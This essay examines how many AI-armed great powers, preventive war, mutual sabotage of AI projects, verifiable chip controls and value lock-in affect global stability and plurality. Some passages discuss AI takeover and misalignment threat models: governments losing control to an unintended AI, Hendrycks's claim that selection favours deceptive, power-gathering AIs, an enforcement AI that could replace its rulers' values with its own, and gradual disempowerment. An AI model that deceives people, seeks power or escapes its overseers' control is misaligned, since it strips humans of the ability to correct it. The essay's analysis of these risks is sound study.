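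Even a small yearly risk of major war adds up. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one such war in a century is 63 percent. Halving the yearly risk still leaves a 39 percent chance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats the eventual failure of nuclear deterrence as a statistical near-certainty and warns that decades without nuclear war have made people complacent. On this view, a peaceful arrangement has to keep getting safer or last long enough for a better one to replace it.

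One objection is that peace can rest on oppression. Mearsheimer himself notes that Hungary and Romania stayed at peace during the Cold War because the Soviet Union controlled both, while denying their people basic freedoms. Tom can reply that people may outlive a tyranny but not a nuclear war. But tyrannies have depended on soldiers who could desert, and his reply is weaker if AI can replace those soldiers.

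### Many powers, two or one

Among n powers there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair, five form ten and twelve form 66. Deutsch and Singer welcomed the extra pairs because an opponent over trade may be an ally over borders, whereas in a world of two camps every dispute sets the same sides against each other. Governments that are nobody's enemy can also mediate. Wayman's 1984 statistical study, *Bipolarity and War*, gives the example of France, which in 1968 offered Paris as a meeting place acceptable to both the United States and North Vietnam.

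Deutsch and Singer also thought that a power with more rivals can give less attention to each. On average, each of n powers can give any one rival 1/(n−1) of its attention. That is all of it with two powers, a quarter with five and an eleventh with twelve. They expected this to slow arms races, which need two governments that watch each other closely.

Mearsheimer draws the opposite conclusion from the same count of pairs, because each additional pair could go to war. Which effect is larger depends on how steeply the risk within a pair falls as the two governments give each other less attention. The table compares two possibilities, with the risk for two powers set at 1.

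| Powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Total risk if a pair's risk falls in proportion to attention | Total risk if it falls with the square of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 66 | 9% | 6 | 0.55 |

The square would be the right rule if, for example, a war could start only when both governments were preoccupied with each other. A dozen powers would then be about half as dangerous as two, whereas under simple proportion they would be six times as dangerous. Neither side of the debate has measured which rule is closer to the truth.

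Averages also hide how much hostility is concentrated in a few pairs of states. Mearsheimer counts six serious rivalries among the 21 possible pairs of seven European states before 1914, and thirteen among the 66 possible pairs of twelve states before 1939. Germany was involved in ten of these nineteen rivalries. Most pairs were never close to war, so a new power adds only as many dangerous pairs as it has enemies.

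Divided attention also does less to stop an arms race than one might expect. Consider five states in Richardson's equations, with the same restraint of 1 and total reaction of 0.5 as before, but with each state's reaction split equally among its four rivals. If a scare makes two of them buy extra weapons, those two shed about two thirds of the excess after 1.4 years, whereas a pair on its own would shed half. But the other three arm in response, so the five together still hold half of the original excess, as much as the pair would hold on its own.

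Waltz thought the danger was divided attention, since a government with many rivals will misjudge some of them. With only two superpowers, each watches the other constantly and is strong enough to rein in its allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

Mearsheimer adds that having many powers makes attack easier and defense harder to organize. Two states can join against a third, as Germany and the Soviet Union did against Poland in 1939. The defenders, meanwhile, each hope that another state will stop the attacker. In the 1930s Britain and France each left the other to deter Germany, and the Soviet Union made its pact with Hitler hoping that Germany would exhaust itself in the west. A state with only one great rival and no strong partner cannot leave deterrence to others, so it arms itself. Two lasting rivals also have time to learn each other's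 limits. After a series of crises up to 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union had an understanding about Berlin, tolerated each other's reconnaissance satellites and agreed on rules for encounters between their navies.

Wohlforth argues that having a single great power favors peace, first because a war between great powers requires at least two. He also argues that a state so far ahead of the others has the means and the motive to calm local conflicts, and that weaker states gain more by siding with it than by opposing it.

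AI complicates the case for two powers. Mearsheimer argues that nuclear weapons make relative strength easy to judge, because extra warheads hardly matter once each side can destroy the other. A small advantage in AI might matter a great deal and would be hard to see. Rendall and colleagues point out that states can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, that tests of its abilities are imprecise, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. Both sides could then expect to win. Each power must correctly judge its strength against every other power's, which requires two judgments in a world of two powers and 132 in a world of twelve. But AI might also make strength easier to judge, by improving intelligence and monitoring arms agreements, so its net effect on miscalculation is unclear.

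### What the record of wars can show

Mearsheimer's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) surveys great-power competition since 1800. According to the India's World summary of the article, there were nine great-power wars in the multipolar period from 1800 to 1945 and no direct war between the superpowers in the bipolar period from 1945 to 1991.

Nine wars in 145 years is about one every sixteen years. If such wars came at random at that rate, 46 years would pass without one only about 6 percent of the time. This overstates the evidence that a two-power world is safer, because great-power wars don't come at random. Multipolar Europe had no major war from 1815 to 1853 or from 1871 to 1914, and each period lasted about as long as the Cold War. Mearsheimer replies that relations were getting worse toward the end of both periods, whereas the Cold War grew safer with time.

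A larger problem is that there has been only one bipolar era in modern times, and it was also nuclear. Mearsheimer attributes the long peace to the division of power between two states, their rough equality, and their nuclear arsenals. All three began within a few years of each other and lasted together. With a single case, statistics cannot separate their effects. A world of many nuclear powers might be just as peaceful if nuclear weapons were the main cause, and two powers without them might be just as safe if the weapons contributed little. Mearsheimer concedes that no empirical study is conclusive and that the case for two powers rests mainly on deduction.

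Older examples don't help much, because scholars disagree on how to classify them. Mearsheimer mentions Athens and Sparta as an apparent bipolar system that went to war. Wayman uses the same war to illustrate multipolarity, since both cities depended on allies they could not risk losing.

Wayman's own study, which covers the major powers from 1815 to 1965, shows how much depends on such choices. It distinguishes how concentrated power is from how far alliances have sorted the powers into blocs, two things that earlier writers had treated as one. On the first measure, Wayman counts the system as bipolar when the two strongest states hold more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. The two measures were almost completely uncorrelated.

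By this measure, power was multipolar for 34 percent of the period, and 27 percent of the wars began in those years, so wars were no more frequent than one would expect by chance. But three quarters of the wars that began under multipolarity were large, including both world wars, while three quarters of those that began under bipolarity were small. For someone who worries mainly about the worst war, this supports Waltz. The pattern for alliances supports Deutsch and Singer, but only in the twentieth century, when a shift toward fewer, tighter blocs tended to come before more war. In the nineteenth century, such a shift tended to come before less war.

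These findings rest on few wars, and none of the correlations accounts for as much as half of the variation in the amount of war. They also don't fit easily with Mearsheimer's count. If two thirds of Wayman's 150 years were bipolar, about 80 of the bipolar years must have fallen before 1945, in a period that Mearsheimer treats as multipolar throughout. Wayman also reports that another political scientist, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, found *more* war in the twentieth century when there were more pairs of blocs. Bueno de Mesquita had included all states, not just the major ones, so a bloc of Finland and Mongolia counted as much as NATO. The nine indicators of alliance blocs that Wayman compared often gave different results, and some gave opposite ones.

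For a world with one power, the main evidence is Monteiro's count of thirteen American war years in the two decades or so after the Cold War, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those decades made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's years at war. This counts against the claim that a single power brings peace in general. It doesn't show that such a world is more warlike than one with two or many powers, a comparison Monteiro does not make. He considers the period too short for a proper test, and the United States followed only one broad strategy throughout it. His theory is that a dominant power that stays involved will fight weaker states, and that if it withdraws, they will fight one another.

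Today's world could in principle help separate the effect of the number of great powers from the effect of nuclear weapons. Mearsheimer counts three great powers since about 2017, the United States, China and Russia, all of them nuclear. They have not fought one another directly, but even at the rate of great-power wars from 1800 to 1945, a decade without one would be slightly more likely than not. In *Correspondence* (2026), a set of replies by Goddard, MacDonald and colleagues to an earlier article by Mearsheimer, Rajesh Rajagopalan disputes the count and sees a two-power contest between the United States and China. If Rajagopalan is right, the past decade provides no evidence about multipolarity.

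### Why uneven growth gives reasons to fight early

The arguments about numbers assume that each power's strength is fixed. But a government that expects to be much weaker next year has a reason to fight this year, even if its rival has done nothing hostile. Scholars call a war fought for this reason a preventive war.

Niou and Ordeshook added a second period to their coalition model, so that actors bargaining in the first period also consider what everyone will hold in the second. One of their examples starts with four actors that hold 120, 80, 60 and 40. As in the earlier five-actor example, the total is 300, the leader needs only one partner to win, and the others can win only if they all join. All four are essential, so without growth all four survive.

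Suppose the leader will grow by 60 percent before the second period and the others will not grow at all. The leader will then hold 192 out of 372, which is more than half, and nobody will be able to stop it. The other three can still win today, but this is their only chance. They can hardly leave the fighting to one another, because the coalition fails if any of them stays out.

The leader can avoid this war by giving up about 4 percent of what it holds, much less than it would lose in a war. If it gives the others 5 units now, its remaining 115 will grow to 184, and the others will hold 185. The leader will still need a partner to win, so nobody has to attack.

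The faster the leader grows, the more it must give up to keep the peace. If it will triple in size, it must give up 45 of its 120 units to end the second period with no more than half. Repeated growth has the same effect. After the small concession in the first example, another round of 60 percent growth would require the leader to give up about 42 units more. Each time, the others have to trust that it will make another concession when it is stronger. If they don't, they have reason to fight at the start, when their chances are best.

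With AI, it is also hard to know what the leader could hand over. It could give away chips, but its researchers would still know how to get more out of the chips it kept. It could share its methods, but that might help a rival overtake it. A shrinking lead isn't necessarily safer than a growing one, because a leader that expects to be caught has its own reason to attack early, while its advantage lasts.

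Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and bombing its data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take the same risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also aggravate the dispute over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

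Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China. The race might lead to war, or the country that starts it might lose. Both governments might also cut corners on safety in their hurry and lose control to an AI that neither intended to build. This last outcome is hard to classify if stability means peace, because humans might lose control without any fighting.

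Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a large American lead would make the world safer, because the United States could use part of the lead to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would let the lead grow without attacking, which the preventive-war model gives reason to doubt. They also see little public sign that China is racing toward superintelligence. Washington has loosened its controls on chip exports more than once, which would be odd in an all-out race. But if American officials keep announcing a race, China may decide it has to join one.

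### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to discourage bids for dominance without war. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded a company that supplies training data for AI. They expect that if a state tries to build a superintelligence for itself alone, its rivals will sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and bomb the data centers if all else failed. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already roughly describes the situation between the great powers. To keep the sabotage from escalating,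 they suggest that states make clear in advance what would trigger each step and build data centers far from cities.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is flawed because nuclear retaliation destroys the country that attacked, while sabotage only takes away what the project would have gained. A state that loses a training run can repair the damage and start again somewhere better protected, so the threat has to work every time. That requires rivals to notice the project early, be able to stop it and be willing to risk the consequences.

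Critics have challenged each of these conditions. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued against the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), while David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked in *Refining MAIM* (2025) for changes that would make the threat an effective deterrent. Noticing a project is hard because a breakthrough in methods may look like ordinary work from outside. Stopping one gets much harder once training is over. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips to train but only a small cluster to run, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. If a state bombs the data center even a week after training ends, a copy of the model could survive elsewhere. As for willingness, Rendall and colleagues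 doubt that either superpower would readily start a war with the other over software.

Supporters can answer that early sabotage need not involve bombs and that even an unreliable threat makes a bid for dominance less attractive. They can add that the alternative may be a race in which nobody is deterred.

Adding more powers makes this kind of deterrence more likely to stop a bid, but also more likely to cause an attack by mistake. Suppose each rival independently has a 40 percent chance of noticing and stopping a bid. The bid then gets through 60 percent of the time against one rival and about 0.4 percent of the time against eleven. But suppose each holder of advanced AI also has a 2 percent chance a year of mistaking any given rival's harmless project for a dangerous one and attacking. The yearly chance of at least one such attack is 4 percent with two holders and 93 percent with twelve.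 These figures exaggerate the danger if most states have no reason to fear one another, but they show why a threat that two careful governments could manage might be reckless if twelve governments relied on it.

Whether this counts as peace depends on how the victims respond. If governments treat sabotage as they treat spying, attacks on AI projects could be constant without leading to a major war. But a missile strike in response to even one attack would start the war that the sabotage was meant to prevent.

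### Restraint, and how states could check it

States could instead agree that nobody will build the most dangerous systems. Barnett, who works at the same institute as Abecassis, describes an agreement that would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips, and restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade. Barnett argues that the spread of AI makes such an agreement harder to reach. The United States and China now lead in both AI and world politics, so a deal between them could bring in most of their allies. If more countries build advanced AI and fewer follow either superpower, negotiators will have to win over each country separately.

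Adding parties could make a deal much less likely. If each necessary party had an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing, two parties would reach a deal 81 percent of the time, and twelve would reach one 28 percent of the time. This gives a new reason for the old preference for two powers, which is that fewer parties have to agree. The argument is weaker if one or two large states could pressure the rest, or if a deal among the biggest chip owners would be enough for some years.

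Those years may be few. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 after four years at the slow end of this range, and fewer than 30 after two years at the fast end. An agreement would therefore have to keep lowering its limit, monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and slow the research itself. A published model is even harder to control, because once anyone can download a dangerous system, states have to watch every cluster that could run it.

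Rivals also need to verify each other's compliance, and some of the verification could be built into the chips. Barnett proposes that new chips work only if their location is repeatedly verified. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within a thousandth of a second means the chip is no more than 150 kilometers away. Other mechanisms would check whether a cluster is training a new model or only running an existing one, so a country could keep using AI in its economy while proving that it wasn't building something stronger. Inspectors and cameras could check that nobody had tampered with the equipment.

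Such guarantees could reduce the motive for preventive war. In the four-actor example, the others feared what the leader would become, and the leader could reassure them only by giving up resources. If it could prove that it was not growing past half, it would not have to give up any. The proof doesn't have to hold forever, as long as the others get enough warning to respond. If a banned training run takes four months and inspectors would notice it within a week, the others would have most of the four months to act, and so no reason to attack on suspicion.

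The mechanisms are still prototypes and demonstrations, and they would have to withstand attack by a government that owns the chips and has plenty of time to take them apart. They also don't cover chips that inspectors don't know about, so a military could comply at every declared data center while hiding another. And a state may refuse a rival's monitoring hardware because it suspects the hardware is meant for spying. If nobody trusts the monitors, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, which would sacrifice the benefits of AI that everyone agrees is safe.

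Talks between Washington and Beijing have so far produced statements of principle more than ways to verify compliance. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This addresses a real danger, because a race pressures governments to automate and leaves them less time to think in a crisis. But neither side can inspect the other's command system to check whether it is keeping its word.

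Barnett suggests starting with information that is easier to check, such as the locations of major data centers, and then exchanging updates on what each country's unreleased AI can do. The START treaties are a hopeful precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept anything similar for AI today. Rendall and colleagues put more hope in joint research on AI safety, which could succeed even if arms control fails. That research would at least make whoever built a superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it.

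### Evidence on numbers and war

Waiting to see whether great-power wars have become rarer would take too long. Compared with the rate from 1800 to 1945, it would take about 48 years without such a war to say with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen. Even that would not show whether AI, nuclear weapons or the number of powers was responsible.

Crises are more common than wars, so they would give an answer sooner. When another country acquires advanced AI, this should affect the pairs of countries that were already hostile. If dangerous confrontations within those pairs decline faster than new hostile pairs appear, Deutsch and Singer are right about attention. If the old rivalries continue as before and the newcomer adds its own, Mearsheimer's pair count is the better guide.

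The argument about miscalculation can be tested more directly. Governments estimate how capable their rivals' AI is, and some of those estimates can later be checked against the facts. If the errors are larger in a world of many AI powers than between two, and especially if governments often underestimate who will side with whom, that would support Waltz. It would also help to know whether countries that depend on the same chips and models come to form military blocs, since a shift toward tighter blocs was associated with more war in Wayman's data for the twentieth century. For sabotage, the relevant evidence is how states respond when they discover that a rival has damaged one of their AI projects. A few cases in which the victim quietly rebuilt would make the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues look much safer, and one in which it retaliated with force would make the scheme look much more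 dangerous. Intelligence agencies probably hold the best records of these events, and they usually keep them secret for decades.

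## The third reading: different values last

Ines counts power centers and Tom counts wars. Noor, a third adviser to the same minister, thinks power centers and wars matter mainly because they affect whether people can go on living in their own way. People want their country to stay independent largely for that reason, and they fear conquest partly because an occupier might not let them.

Ines and Tom could both call a world stable if its twelve powers lived in peace but had all come to share one way of life. Noor asks them to compare it with a world where one federal government rules thousands of communities, which worship, raise children and settle disputes differently and each have some say over their laws. Many people would rather live in the second world, which suggests they want independence and peace mostly for the sake of something else.

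Her second argument is that everyone may be wrong about morality. Respectable people defended slavery for centuries, and many of its early opponents came from small religious groups, such as the Quakers, whose neighbors found them odd. A world with a single outlook may contain nobody who can see its mistakes. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on the long-term future, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) advises people to act as if they had almost no idea what the best achievable futures would look like. He aims instead for "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself toward a very good outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that in such a state many moral views can flourish and many futures remain open.

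Some ways of life, such as those built on slavery, add to the world's variety but don't deserve protection. Anyone who values plurality therefore needs a minimum standard that every community must meet. Philosophers disagree about how demanding that standard should be and what would hold a world of such different communities together.

### Truce, consensus and the right to leave

Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that genuine goods conflict. More liberty can mean less equality, and no arrangement fully provides both. If he was right, a world that settles on one ranking of goods loses something even if the ranking is decent.

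John Rawls asked in *Political Liberalism* (1993) how people who disagree this deeply could share institutions for generations. He thought free people who reason in good faith will go on disagreeing about religion and morality, and that only oppression could make them all agree. They might still tolerate one another as a truce, which Rawls called a *modus vivendi*. His example was Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when both believed a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy. Each side would have dropped toleration as soon as it was strong enough to win. Rawls wanted an *overlapping consensus*, in which each group supports the shared rules for reasons drawn from its own beliefs, so the consensus survives a change in the balance of power.

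AI could test many truces in that way. In the coalition model, a leader with 40 percent of the world's resources came to hold more than half by growing while the others did not. Any neighbors whose ways of life had depended on a truce would then have to rely on the leader's goodwill.

John Gray drew the opposite lesson in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). He thought that ways of life can be good and still incompatible, so people will never agree on shared principles, and that a supposed consensus may only mean that liberals have won. He preferred a modus vivendi that people keep renegotiating, with a short list of universal evils that no regime may inflict. Gray's approach looks more achievable between Washington and Beijing. But renegotiation requires both sides to have something to bargain with, and rapid growth could take that away from one of them.

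Robert Nozick thought that no single community could be best for everyone, so in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he proposed a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities. His solution relies on neither shared principles nor a balance of power. A community may be as strict as it likes with its members, but it can't force anyone to join or stay. A central authority protects communities from one another and enforces the right to leave. That right is of little use to someone who has never heard of the alternatives, which Nozick recognized as a problem for children. AI tutors could tell every child about other ways of life, or they could shape a child's wishes so well that the child never thinks of leaving.

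### How AI could fix one set of values

Every past attempt to make a set of values permanent has run into the same obstacles. Rulers die, their successors think differently, officials bend the rules, and foreigners interfere. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) as part of MacAskill's essay series. The essay explains how advanced AI could remove these obstacles within a few decades.

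The essay takes its definition of global value lock-in from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in*. Lock-in happens when the set of values that powerful actors might hold shrinks to a much smaller one, and it becomes very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt values from outside it. Society can still change in other ways. The definition depends on how much uncertainty disappears, so there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary lasting influence.

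Suppose a world government wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and it builds every police and military robot to obey that AI. It stores copies of the AI's weights in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the working copies learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever a court has to interpret the American constitution.

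Enforcement might not be necessary. Most future minds may be AIs, and whoever builds them will choose what the AIs want. People might also fix their own convictions. A zealot, for example, might choose to become unable to doubt. A regime that designs its citizens can do without secret police, because none of them will want to rebel. A right of exit would not protect them either, because none of them would want to leave.

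The rulers don't need all of this technology at the start. If a government can hold power for ten years, it can use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10 percent, the government has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to about 10,000 years because each is twice as long as the last. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the government has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

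The weak point is the AI itself, which would have to keep its goal intact through centuries of learning. Nobody can yet guarantee that for even a few months. If it failed, plurality would not necessarily return, because the AI might replace its rulers' values with its own and lock those in.

Lock-in doesn't require a world government either. If defense became permanently easier than attack, a dozen powers could hold their territory indefinitely, and each could fix its own values at home. Ines would be delighted, and Tom probably would be too. Noor's view would depend on what she wants to keep. Some of today's variety would survive in the differences between the twelve societies, but people would mostly lose the ability to notice mistakes and try something new, because the dissenters inside each society would be gone.

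### When competition rewards giving things up

A world can also lose its variety while every power center survives and nobody tries to fix anything in place. Suppose two societies are equally large. One spends a fifth of its surplus on things it values for their own sake, such as festivals, care for the very old and a weekly day of rest. The other reinvests everything. If full reinvestment brings growth of 5 percent a year, the first society grows by 4 percent, and its share of their combined output falls from half to 28 percent in a century. If AI raises growth under full reinvestment to 50 percent, the first society grows by 40 percent and its share falls to 28 percent in fourteen years. By then it is also about a hundred times richer than when it started, so its people needn't suffer. But it has much less weight in any bargain with its neighbor, and it may give up the day of rest.

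Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the sabotage proposal, makes a more general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. He expects AI systems to meet all three conditions, as companies and armies copy the systems that perform best and drop the rest. Systems that deceive people or gather power could spread this way even if nobody wanted them to.

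*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a related argument to institutions. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over these roles, institutions can drift away from what people want without any coup, and each institution that drifts makes the others harder to correct. A government funded by taxes on automated companies has less reason to listen to voters who want to regulate those companies. A minority culture would be especially vulnerable, because its survival often depends on an employer needing its members or a politician needing their votes.

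The AI researcher Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, offers the best reply to these arguments. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced the others, because organisms have limited energy and must specialize. When one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving to exploit its weaknesses, which partly limits its success. Competition also produced human kindness, loyalty and anger at cheats, because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't. Beren therefore expects many competing AIs to develop something like cooperative values too.

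Beren also lists the conditions for this, and AI could make several of them no longer hold. Cooperation benefits agents when they have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember who cheated and gain from trade. Very large gaps in power would remove the reason to cooperate. AIs that could merge with one another would have less need for the compromises that separate agents make. An AI able to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit it would not need a rule against cheating.

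Even if the conditions hold, Noor can object that the variety among plankton is in how they survive. Competing AIs might trust and help one another, as members of a guild do, and still have no place for a human village and its customs.

Agreements can solve part of the problem. If both societies in the example would rather keep a day of rest, they can agree that neither will work on it, and then neither falls behind. An agreement can't help if one society cares only about growth, because resting would mean giving up growth. The other society's remaining choices are to outgrow it, restrain it by force or accept a smaller share.

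### How copying makes actors more alike

Actors that don't compete can still become alike by copying one another, often for good reasons, as when a neighbor has a better school system. Suppose that each year every society moves 5 percent of the way toward the average of all societies. Half of the original differences are gone after about 14 years and nine tenths after about 45. If societies also keep inventing new customs, their differences don't vanish but settle at about three times the size of a typical year's new differences. A world with a lot of copying can therefore stay varied if its societies also invent a lot.

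AI changes both sides of this balance. People learn foreign customs slowly and imperfectly, but AIs can pass on exact skills and dispositions by sharing weights. Beren compares this to bacteria swapping genes and suggests it could make a population of AIs more uniform. Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites studies in which such training reduced the variety of a model's output and others in which AI made its users more alike. Since users' writing becomes training text, each effect could strengthen the other.

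### How alike different models are

Many independent actors could also become more alike by relying on models that give the same advice. The severity of this problem depends on how similar the models are, which researchers have tested directly since 2025.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. They compared answers using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The maximum similarity is 1, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

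These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request would be anyway. As a reference, Jiang and colleagues gave answers to *unrelated* requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Typical similarities were 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs passed 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Answers to the same request in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the apparent sameness came from the models answering the same question.

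Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had asked people the same questions. The river is an ancient metaphor, and people might overuse it too. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared people's answers with those of 23 open-weight models. They used 390 requests in 13 languages, each of which at least three volunteers had already answered. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from two different people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque. Length may explain part of the gap, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, and Davey and colleagues checked the effect of length only on repeated answers from a single model.

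*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the problems of length and similarity scores by allowing only one-word answers. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted exact matches. For 20 of the categories, older surveys record what people say first.

| | 105 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share saying "oak" for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Average share of the most common answer, 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
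| Effective number of answers, 14 categories | 2.2 | 8.9 |

Each model counts once in the last row, so a model that repeats itself doesn't lower the number. The people were American students around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, so the comparison with the models isn't exact. But students at similar colleges aren't a very diverse group, so a broader sample would probably make the gap larger.

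None of this concerns values, but a few studies do. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models chose what to do in 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and the values behind their choices correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair of models. The average of 47 people also correlated with the models at 0.99, although those people differed a lot from one another, so each model resembled the average person. If that is right, a society that hands its decisions to these models would get decisions that reflect ordinary values but not those of people far from the average.

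Other evidence is mixed on how close the models' values are to one another. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) places them at the edge of the range of human values, grouped more tightly than any human population it examined. The investor Tunguz describes a test by *The Economist* in which 25 models took the World Values Survey, a long-running questionnaire used in about 100 countries. Most of them favored self-expression over a focus on basic needs, but they were far apart from one another. The studies used different models, questions and mapping methods, any of which can change the distances. The safest reading is that models share a general leaning but differ on particular questions.

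The similarity also isn't inevitable. Parikh tested several open models at successive stages of training and found that they moved most toward the common answers when developers first trained them on examples of good replies. In one case, the share of answers that matched the most popular one rose from 23 to 54 percent. The raw model already leaned toward the popular answers, but developers' choices affected how strongly it favored them.

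### What AI does to the people who use it

Similarity between models matters less if people who take their advice still act differently from one another. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested this for fiction in 2024, in an experiment where people wrote very short stories and some of them could get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better, which gave each writer a good reason to use the AI, but those stories were also more like one another.

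The kind of AI makes a difference. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote essays with a model tuned on human feedback. The essays varied less from author to author because the model's contributions were less varied. An older model without that tuning did not have this effect.

AI writing assistants can also shift people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favored one side, and both their texts and their answers to a survey afterward leaned toward that side. The experiment measured views right after one session, so it doesn't show whether such shifts last. If they do, a leaning shared by all popular models would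 push many people's views in the same direction.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied code that people submitted to programming contests between 2019 and mid-2026. More and more of them started their random number generators with the number 42, an old programmers' joke that AI models repeat. But Burtch measured the wording of the code separately from the approach to the problem, and argues that AI makes the wording more alike but not necessarily the ideas. Likewise, a community whose members write with AI may come to sound like the same chatbot and still run its affairs as it always has.

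### AI designed for many sets of norms

Developers could try to build variety into their models. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three goals for this "pluralistic alignment". A model could present the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. It could take on a particular outlook when a user asks. Or it could give answers in the same proportions as a given population, so that if 30 percent of people hold a view, the model gives that view 30 percent of the time.

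These goals suit different situations. Someone forming an opinion may want to see the whole range of views, while a religious school may want a tutor that shares its outlook. An answer drawn at random from the population's views would be useless to a person with one medical decision to make.

Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere go further in a 2025 paper that compares society to a patchwork quilt. They reject the assumption that reasonable people would agree on one morality if they talked long enough. What counts as appropriate depends on the setting, so a joke that works in a comedy club is wrong at a funeral. They propose that AI systems take their norms from the context and adapt as norms change, that communities be able to customize the systems, and that many overlapping bodies govern them instead of one. This is close to Gray's view of politics. It fits less well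 with MacAskill's, since he hopes that a society with many outlooks can eventually reach something near the best possible future.

Customization has its own dangers. Somebody has to say what a community's norms are, and its leaders may describe them to suit themselves. A tutor that faithfully teaches a sect's values could help the sect keep its children from learning about any others. If one company provides all the customized versions, the variety lasts only as long as that company allows it. A community that adapts an open model itself is better protected against that last danger.

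It is also unclear how well customization works. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) describes how an early version of GPT-3 changed the values in texts from other cultures when it summarized them. A user might not notice, because the altered summary can still read smoothly. Models have improved greatly since then, so this shows that customization can fail this way but doesn't show how often it does with today's models.

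### Would one strong guarantor do better?

Nozick's framework needs somebody to stop communities from attacking one another and from imprisoning their members. A dozen rival powers may do this badly. Each can oppress minorities at home, and the others may not intervene because they want to avoid a war. A single guarantor could protect people against their own local rulers, as the American federal government did in 1957 when it sent troops to escort nine Black students into a school in Little Rock. It could also enforce a day of rest everywhere, so that no society had to give one up to compete. With advanced AI, it could put the right to leave a community in a constitution that no later government could repeal.

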